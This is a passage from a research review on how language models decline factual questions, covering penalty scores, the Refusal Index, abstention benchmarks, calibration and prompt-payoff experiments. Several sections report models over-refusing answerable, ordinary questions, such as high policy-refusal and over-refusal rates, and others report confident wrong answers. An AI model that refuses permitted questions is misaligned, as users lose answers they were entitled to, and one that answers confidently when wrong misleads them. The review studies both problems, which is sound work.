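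Ravikumar applied this to the eight models in the original SimpleQA results, all from 2024. The table shows four of them, in percentages, with the SimpleQA F-score worked out from the same rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | F-score | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
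| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.1 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $k=2$, Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest of the eight models despite having one of the lowest accuracies, and o1-preview falls to fifth. But at both penalties, refusing every question scores higher than any of the models. A model is worth using only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds the break-even chance. The highest share is 47%, for o1-preview, which therefore scores above 0 only when $k$ is below 0.89. It also ranks first throughout that range, so the top-ranked model changes only at penalties where using none of the models would be better.

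Further down, the order changes at penalties where the models are still useful. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet only when $k$ is below 0.38. At $k=0.5$, GPT-4o scores 7.8 and Claude scores 10.9, so a user who considers an error half as bad as a correct answer is good should prefer Claude, even though accuracy and the F-score both put GPT-4o ahead.

Rescoring fixed answers shows how useful a model's existing behaviour is at each penalty for errors, but not how the model would behave if it were told the penalty. The score also mixes knowledge with self-knowledge, because a model can raise it by learning more facts or by choosing better when to refuse. Ravikumar recommends publishing the refusal rate and a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score of the answers given, alongside the range.

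### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to measure only the second of these abilities. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it incorrectly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the harder of two questions, 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty, and negative if it tends to refuse the easier ones.

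An evaluator could estimate these probabilities by asking each question many times. Pan and colleagues use their two passes instead, a normal run and then forced answers to the refused questions, and fill the gap with a statistical assumption:

1. Each question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to refuse it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. Together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation $\rho$.
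2. The model refuses when the first score passes a cut-off and is wrong when the second passes another. The evaluator sets these cut-offs to match the observed refusal rate and error rate.
3. The evaluator finds the $\rho$ that best explains how often refusals and errors fall on the same questions.
4. A standard formula converts this into a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

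With the threshold at 0.7, the imaginary model refuses 40% of the 20 questions and gets 35% wrong when forced to answer. If refusals and errors were unrelated, they would coincide on 14% of the questions, but they coincide on 25%. These rates give a $\rho$ of about 0.68 and a Refusal Index of about 0.67.

Values of the index are easier to interpret with an example. Suppose a model refuses half of all questions and would get half of all questions right if forced to answer. With an index of 0, it answers 25% of all questions correctly and 25% incorrectly. With an index of 0.48, the shares are about 33% and 17%, and with an index of 1 they are 50% and 0%. The highest index among the 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA was 0.52.

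### How stable the index is

If the assumption holds, a prompt that makes a model more cautious should change the refusal rate but not the index. Pan and colleagues tested this with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees and included zero, one, four or six refusals among their ten worked examples. For each score, they calculated the coefficient of variation across the prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Averaged over five models, it was 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.22 for the SimpleQA F-score and 0.47 for a "weighted score".

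The 0.47 for the weighted score seems to reflect how much the error rate varied, so it is little evidence about scores with a moderate penalty. The formula is $c - p(1-r)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right at which answering and refusing score the same. Pan and colleagues say they set $p$ to 0.2, equivalent to a penalty of 0.25, but the weighted scores they list for SimpleQA match a $p$ of 1. At that value, the formula gives minus the share of wrong answers, with no credit for right ones. At least two of the models' changes between prompts also fit a $p$ of 1.

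The index was steady for four of the five models, with coefficients from 0.03 to 0.09, but the coefficient for Gemma-3-12B was 0.23. The index is also unsteady on the invented answers, where refusing below a confidence of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 gives values of about 0.21, 0.26, 0.67 and 0.27. It varies because the model's confidence ranks the answers too unevenly for a bell curve to describe, and because 20 answers are far too few. Even on real tests, Pan and colleagues found that the index needed about 25% more questions than the F-score to be equally stable.

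Pan and colleagues also tried replacing the bell curve with three other statistical models and report that the bell curve fitted best on average. This is weak support because, once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number in the two-by-two table can vary, and each of the four models can be adjusted to match it whenever refusals and errors tend to coincide. The stability across prompts is better evidence, as is a comparison with repeated sampling. They asked models each question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of answering rather than refusing separated right answers from wrong ones. The resulting AUROC correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index.

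The index ranked models less consistently. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight settings (the four prompts on SimpleQA and four other hallucination tests), using an agreement measure that runs from 0 to 1. They give 0.25 as the value for random rankings.

| Score | Agreement | After removing accuracy | After removing refusal rate | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
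| Refusal Index | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The F-score ranks models much more consistently, but mainly because accurate models stay accurate across settings. When Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effect of accuracy, the agreement between the F-score's rankings fell below the random value. The Refusal Index's agreement stayed at about 0.5 when they removed the effect of accuracy, either alone or together with the effect of refusal rate, but dropped to 0.35 when they removed only the effect of refusal rate. The index seems to measure something other than accuracy, but an agreement of 0.5 also means that the model that refuses best in one setting is often not the best in another.

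### Who bears the cost of errors

The index ignores the refusal rate by design, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers users will see. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.52 on the index and GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. Haiku refused 93% of the questions, answered 2% correctly and got about 5% wrong. GPT-4.1 refused 6%, answered 34% correctly and got about 60% wrong.

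If an error loses half as many points as a correct answer gains, GPT-4.1 scores about 0.04 points per question and Haiku scores almost nothing. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, GPT-4.1 scores about −0.26 and Haiku about −0.02, so Haiku does much less harm, though refusing every question would be slightly better. Each model's Refusal Index is the same under both weightings.

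The index is more useful to a developer who can change how often a model refuses. Pan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, of two models that would be equally accurate if forced to answer, the one with the higher index gives more correct answers at any given refusal rate. The developer still has to choose that rate, based on how harmful an error would be. Someone who uses the model with its default settings has to accept that choice, and needs to know the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals as well as the index.

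## What refusal benchmarks have found

The broadest refusal benchmark is AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely refused a question that had an answer. Recall varied far more. It was almost perfect on a dataset about unknowable matters such as future events, and almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed.

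Qwen2.5 32B had the best recall, averaging 0.71 across the datasets. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 averaging 0.66 at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion.

### Reasoning training and recall

Two of the models were reasoning versions of other models in the test. Their developers had trained them further to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Refusal recall |
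|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, trained from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals but much worse at refusing. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in refusal recall of 24%, which appears to mean 24 percentage points, since the drops in the table are 0.20 and 0.28. Relative to the original recall, the average loss is about 35%.

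The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Many expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, measured recall rose and precision fell.

The evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall is weaker. OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 0.80 and a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's recall of 0.69. Changing how much o1 reasoned had no consistent effect. On science questions with the background removed, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at the default and 0.60 at high effort. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

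### Current models and the mix of questions

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models, though both test agents that carry out tasks with tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and decline in the other. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always declines passes none.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should decline | Both right |
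|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, make opposite errors but score about the same. Of the 251 pairs on which both had usable results, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone passed 35 and Opus 4.7 alone passed 36.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. It includes 12 questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, each asked three times, so 36 of the 714 runs (5%) are unanswerable. The table shows precision and recall calculated from the published refusal counts and percentages, and what precision would be if half the runs were unanswerable.

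| Model | Recall | Over-refusal rate | Precision, 5% unanswerable | Precision, 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-6 Astra's precision is 0.29 or 0.89 for the same behaviour, depending on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A precision near 1 on AbstentionBench therefore may not carry over to ordinary use, where most questions have an answer. Gemini 3 Flash refused only five times, all on unanswerable questions, so its precision is perfect.

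Opus 5.5 and Astra both refused nearly every unanswerable run, but on questions that required recognizing something, Opus refused 4.2% of runs and Astra 38.8%. When Astra refused these questions, it usually stopped after two tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. It refused 25 of them all three times, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Some of Astra's refusals therefore seem to come from looking too little rather than from misjudging what it knows. The recall figures come from only 12 questions, so the gap between Opus and Sonnet could be due to chance.

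### Do calibration and refusal rank models alike?

*RefusalBench* measures both on the same questions. It starts from 100 questions that every frontier model in the study could answer from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then rewrote the question or passage to introduce a flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise, at one of three strengths. The question is still answerable with the weakest flaws, but a model should refuse at the two stronger levels. All four models checking the resulting 1,600 items had to approve each one, and a human expert passed 93.1% of a sample of 180. Because the models could answer the original questions, failures on the altered ones are more likely to come from the flaw than from a lack of knowledge.

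GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 17.8% of the answerable questions but missed 21.5% of the necessary refusals. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other.

The models attached one of five confidence labels to every response, including refusals. The five-bin ECE ranged from 0.286 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.546 for GPT-4.1. Sonnet 4 also had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%, on a measure that requires naming the right reason for refusing.

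This agreement is less informative than it looks because both metrics mostly reflect the same mistakes. Between 73% and 99% of each model's responses had the top confidence label, which the calculation treats as 95%, so ECE depends mostly on how often those responses were right. At the top label, Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 40.6%, which gives gaps of 0.265 and 0.544, close to their overall ECEs. Wrong answers to answerable questions made up at most 3% of responses, so nearly all the errors were refusing wrongly, failing to refuse or giving the wrong reason.

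*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,080 questions, 213 of which have no supported answer. These ask about invented names, link real things in ways no source supports, or leave out something essential. The models could answer, say they didn't know, or refuse on policy grounds. The precision column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refusal recall | Over-refusal rate | Refusal precision | ECE of answers |
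|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Base | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

FLAN-T5-Base never refused. It has the lowest ECE, probably as an artefact of the scoring, which assigns a confidence of 50% when a model states none. FLAN-T5-Base got 23.8% of all questions right, so a constant confidence of 50% would give an ECE of 0.262, and its actual ECE is 0.260. The ECEs of the two larger FLAN-T5 models are also within 0.002 of the values this calculation gives.

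Among the other five models in the table, those with lower ECE have higher recall. This is partly because any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, which raises the ECE of an overconfident model. Llama-3-8B gave nearly 190 such answers. It also had the highest precision and the worst ECE, so the models rank differently by ECE than by precision.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* measures refusal and calibration separately. Its 3,000 questions cover invented entities, events after a model's training, very obscure facts and values missing from a supplied document. Its three scores measure how often the model refuses or hedges (restraint), how often it avoids an unqualified wrong answer, and how well calibrated it is on unqualified answers. Combined scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Calibration did not reliably rise or fall with restraint, but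 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The restraint score has no penalty for over-refusal, so a model that refuses every question gets full marks. A model also loses points for correctly stating one of the obscure facts without qualification. The second score doesn't penalize these correct answers, so it exceeds the restraint score by exactly their share of all responses.

### Policy refusals in the count

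In the *Know2Guess* test, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave policy refusals on 67% of the questions, although the answerable ones came from ordinary question sets on trivia, science, medicine and common sense. A model this small may have misused the label. Meng and colleagues gave these responses no credit. The published rates imply that counting the policy refusals as knowledge-based refusals would have raised recall from 0.46 to at least 0.64 and lowered precision from 0.48 to at most 0.23.

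The same problem affects frontier models with strong safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry questions that Fable 5 refused. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18% with these retries and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference of 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. An evaluator who treated these refusals as admissions of ignorance would conclude that Fable 5 is very poor at judging what it knows.

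### Right, wrong and refused answers

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the earlier penalty score with $k=1$. Its hallucination rate is the share of responses other than correct ones that are wrong:

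$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{refused}}$$

The hallucination rate resembles the missed refusal rate, but it counts every refusal as warranted. For the 20 invented answers with the threshold at 0.7, the hallucination rate is 2/10, or 0.20. The missed refusal rate is 2/7, or 0.29, because three of the eight refused questions would have had correct answers. A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 0. Artificial Analysis has listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the leader on this measure, at 1%.

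The published figures make it possible to separate the three outcomes, to within a point or two:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
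| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The first two rows come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. At that time, only three frontier models had a net score above 0. Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's score is not strictly comparable with the others, though dropping those questions lowered most models' scores.

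In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about as many correct answers as its predecessor but refused 19 percentage points more often, and its wrong answers fell by 18 points. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, nearly all the extra refusals replaced errors. GPT-5.5 later had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's results, but its net score was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's because it seldom refused.

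Fable 5.2 refused about as often as Fable 5.1 but gave about half as many wrong answers, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. When it doesn't give a correct answer, it is still more likely to give a wrong one than to refuse. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so the model with the highest net score isn't the one that best avoids answering what it doesn't know. The Fable results also involve a fallback model, which may have produced some of the answers.

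System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, sometimes include the same kind of comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so if that difference is real, the additional wrong answers outnumbered the additional correct ones.

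### What a fixed set of questions can show

Comparing models on a fixed set of questions is fair if developers haven't trained on those questions. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that published questions have inflated the scores.

It is hard to show that a model refuses because it recognizes its own ignorance. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot their unanswerable questions from short sequences of letters and words. The classifier had no information about the subjects, but it identified 46% of the unanswerable questions in the test and flagged none of the answerable ones. As a refusal rule, it would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.46. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" helped it identify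 the invented questions. A language model could use similar cues, so Meng and colleagues don't treat a high refusal rate on these questions as proof of self-knowledge.

Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger test, *PHANTOMBENCH*, from 62,411 invented terms and names. They made these by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any response that gives information about an invented term or name counts as a hallucination, so the evaluator doesn't need a reference answer.

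Six small open models tested on the full set treated nonexistent concepts as real 16.2% of the time on average when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Tests on parts of the set brought the total to 23 models, and even frontier models often failed to refuse when the question assumed the concept existed.

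Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with real ones and concluded that the invented ones can stand in for rare real concepts. This would help because it is difficult to collect thousands of real facts that a given model probably hasn't learned. But they also found that models which refused more on invented concepts tended to refuse more on existing ones, so similar behaviour on invented and rare concepts could reflect general caution. Human raters found the invented names less specific than rare real ones, so the substitution is imperfect for names. A model may also know a rare real concept, in which case refusing would be a mistake.

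Question difficulty also affects the result. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared how well seven models' confidence separated right from wrong answers in English and in 16 African languages. On translations of the same questions, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions so that accuracy matched, but most of it remained when he compared questions with the same difficulty in English. Even then, the models were less accurate in the African languages at nearly every difficulty level, so the comparison can't show whether the gap comes from weaker self-knowledge or from the questions being harder in those languages.

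To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average, even with the best confidence threshold chosen after the results were known.

### Judges and hedged answers

AbstentionBench uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify responses as refusals or non-refusals. In a test sample, Llama found 83% of the real refusals, and 86% of the responses it labelled as refusals were refusals. Together with its overall accuracy of 88%, these figures imply that it mislabelled about 9% of non-refusals as refusals.

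If these error rates held for every question, a model that refused perfectly would have a measured recall of 0.83. Its measured precision would be about 0.90 if half the questions were unanswerable, but only about 0.51 if a tenth were, because more of the apparent refusals would be answers that the judge had misgraded. The judge's errors would also shrink differences between models, so a real gap of 0.32 in recall would appear as 0.24.

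The real error rates are probably lower, since precision near 1 would be difficult to reach with so many false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately included cases in their sample that an earlier judge was likely to have got wrong. The high precision could also come from the prompt, which shows the judge each question's label and warns that it may be unreliable. A judge that leans towards the label will tend to classify responses as refusals when the model should have refused and as answers when it should have answered, which inflates both precision and recall. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a study of training models to refuse, still uses this prompt.

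A stronger judge wouldn't necessarily raise the scores. When GPT-4o labelled a response as a refusal, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 77% of the real refusals, so it would give a model lower recall than Llama did. *TIAR* (2026) gives the Llama judge's accuracy as 82.3% and attributes the figure to AbstentionBench, but the AbstentionBench paper gives 88%.

Benchmarks differ in whether they count a hedged answer as a refusal. Under the AbstentionBench prompt, an approximate answer with a disclaimer can count as a refusal, whereas SimpleQA treats a hedged guess as an answer.

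The choice affects both metrics. Suppose the imaginary model refuses the four invented questions with confidence below 0.6 and hedges on the four at 0.65, giving its best guess with a warning:

| Hedges count as | Refusals | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | ECE of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.183 |
| Answers | 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.238 |

Counting hedges as refusals makes all three scores look better, even though the user reads the same 20 responses. If evaluators report hedges separately, readers can calculate the scores either way.

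Errors in grading the answers also shift ECE. If a model always states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.10. If the judge marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong, measured accuracy falls to 76% and ECE rises to 0.14. The same mistakes would make an underconfident model look better calibrated.

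## Experiments that change prompts, payoffs and training

Benchmarks compare models that differ in many ways, so they rarely show why one model refuses better than another. An experiment can change just the prompt, the payoffs or the training and keep everything else the same. Such experiments help show whether a model refuses when its confidence is low, and whether a change that improves calibration also improves refusals.

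### Paying a model to refuse

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt how many points each kind of response would earn. Their most detailed results are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. However, the appendix gives the model's identifier as GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which model produced these results. Even when the model said "I don't know", it had to give a best guess and a confidence in the same response, so every question has a forced answer.

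The table compares three versions of the prompt. All three ask for confidence and offer 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second adds 0.4 points for refusing. The third also adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The precision figures are calculated from the published rates, and the ECE covers best guesses as well as answers.

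| Prompt | Coverage | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | Over-refusal rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.131 |
| 0.4 points for refusing | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 points and principles | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.104 |

The reward nearly doubles recall, and the principles raise it further, while precision falls. The model got about 55% of its forced answers wrong, so random refusals would have a precision of 0.55. About 66% of the extra refusals that came with the principles were warranted.

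However, the model still answered too often given the payoffs in the prompt. With 0.4 points for refusing, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 0.7. Under the third prompt, 64.5% of the model's answers were right, and it would have earned about 0.34 points per question, compared with 0.40 for refusing every question.

GPT-5 mini tended to refuse when its stated confidence was low. Under the third prompt, its confidence in the guesses it had first withheld peaked near 0.3, while the right answers it gave mostly had a confidence of 0.8 or more. But the model stated its confidence after refusing, so it may have chosen a low number to match the refusal. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage from 0.56 to 0.25 and made the refusals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

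### Better calibration without better refusals

In the table above, ECE and refusal recall improve together, but this depends on the payoffs. When wrong answers carried no penalty, adding the same reward and principles raised recall from 0.20 to 0.49 but worsened ECE from 0.133 to 0.156.

Zong and colleagues also compared their full prompt with simpler methods that rank answers by a confidence score and withhold the lowest-scoring ones. They set the cut-off so that each model's coverage matched across methods. The last row, for GPT-4o mini, shows a coverage of 0.53 but has no such comparison.

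| Model | How it refuses | ECE | Precision | Recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Full prompt | 0.104 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini | Verbalized confidence cut-off | 0.172 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | Full prompt | 0.446 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | Token probability cut-off | 0.443 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | Full prompt | 0.330 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

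For GPT-5 mini, the full prompt gives much better calibration than the token probability cut-off but slightly worse refusals. For Llama 3 8B, the two methods have almost the same ECE, but the cut-off withholds more than twice as many right answers. GPT-4o mini has about three times the ECE of GPT-5 mini under the same prompt, but catches about the same share of its errors and withholds slightly fewer right answers. With more than 14,000 questions, chance is unlikely to explain ECE gaps this large. A change in ECE is therefore a poor guide to whether refusals have improved.

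### Do models respond to the size of the payoff?

A model that weighed its confidence against the payoffs would refuse more often as the break-even chance rose, but GPT-5 mini hardly did so. With a penalty of 1 for errors and no principles in the prompt, raising the reward for refusing from 0.2 to 0.8 moved the break-even chance from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowered coverage only from 0.69 to 0.65. Introducing a reward of any size had a much larger effect than increasing it did.

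Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs. Offering 100 points for a right answer lowered the break-even chance of being right to 1.4%, and deducting 100 for a wrong answer raised it to 99.4%. Refusal recall was 0.40 with the large reward and 0.47 with the large penalty. When refusing earned 40 points, more than any answer could earn, the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

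*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this more directly in small open models. The main experiments used 12 model versions, three post-training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal $t$, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above $t$. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

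| Average share of questions refused | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised the refusal rate from 20% to 91% at $t=0.75$. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered refusals slightly, with or without the line. With the line, the refusal rate was already too high to rise much, but that doesn't explain why it didn't rise without the line.

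The models' individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the threshold should never refuse a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the share of questions with such reversals ranged from 1% to 40% across the 12 versions.

High recall came at the cost of refusing almost everything. For comparison, Moon tried refusing outside the model. A program withheld the forced answer unless the model's P(True), adjusted using graded answers, was above the threshold. Precision and recall at $t=0.5$ can be worked out from the published coverage and scores, if we assume that the "I abstain" line didn't change the answers the models still gave:

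| Method at $t=0.5$ | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Threshold on adjusted P(True) | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The models got about 53% of the forced answers wrong, so random refusals would have had a precision of about 53%, and the refusals the line produced were barely more precise. The second row shows that the models had some usable knowledge of which answers were right, but they made little use of it when refusing.

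One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their refusal rate by only about three percentage points.

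Moon also compared the models' decisions with their stated confidence. The models answered only 6.2 percentage points more often when their confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This is a weak link, although the models gave very high confidence so often that there was little variation to compare with their decisions.

Frontier models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon notes that the four models Kalai and colleagues tested refused more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that refuses everything.

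### The answer-or-pass test

Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models the same questions in several formats. In one, the models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. In another, they chose whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Answering scores more on average than passing if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, answering would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average.

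The models stated a confidence of 90 or more for most questions, but they passed on about 3,500 of those (26.8%). The rank correlation between stated confidence and the decision to answer or pass was −0.069. Ghosh and colleagues had required at least 0.60 to treat the two as measures of the same thing.

A rule of refusing whenever stated confidence is below two-thirds doesn't explain these passes. A cut-off above 90 could explain some of them, but then the decisions would clearly correlate with confidence, which they don't. An evaluator therefore can't use these models' stated confidence to predict what they will refuse, or use their refusals to check whether that confidence is honest.

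Passing may often have been sensible, because the models' stated confidence was far too high. Their decisions could depend on a signal that the stated number doesn't reflect. That would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that refusals tracked the models' confidence in earlier forced answers.

All five models were small, and one had no instruction tuning, so some may not have understood the scoring. GPT-5 mini showed a much closer link between its decision and its confidence, but it gave both in the same response, where it could make them agree. Testing a large model with separate prompts would help show whether size or the shared response explains the difference.

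### A 25% and an 80% threshold

In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) tested whether models that process text and images refuse more when errors are penalized more heavily. The models saw a long sequence of numbers or video frames and had to judge whether a short sequence or an event had occurred in it. They could answer yes, no or unsure.

In one condition, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, and the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than 25% confident. In the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, and the stated threshold was 80%. Since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, a model should never refuse in the first condition. In the second, it should refuse whenever its confidence is below 80%.

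| Model and material | Coverage at 25% | Coverage at 80% | Accuracy of answers at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 30B, text | 100% | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, text | 99.5% | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni, text | 39.3% | 47.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, artificial video | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, real video (64 frames) | 67.0% | 60.8% | 73.8% |

The 6.2-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL is the largest in the study. Several models answered more often when the penalty for errors was higher. Qwen3-VL answered nearly every text question under the 80% threshold with 74% accuracy, so it lost about 0.3 points per question, while refusing every question would have scored 0.

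Berman and Deng did not force answers to the refused questions, so refusal precision and recall cannot be computed. A partial substitute is a model's accuracy under the lower threshold on the questions it refused only under the higher one. Qwen2.5-VL was 56 percentage points less accurate on the real-video questions it dropped than on those it kept, so its few extra refusals were well chosen.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of refusal here because the study also counted a response as a refusal if it used the wrong format or ran out of space before reaching an answer. This could explain some of the low coverage among models that reason at length. The models didn't state their confidence, so the study cannot show whether they ignored the threshold or were too confident for it to matter.

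### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

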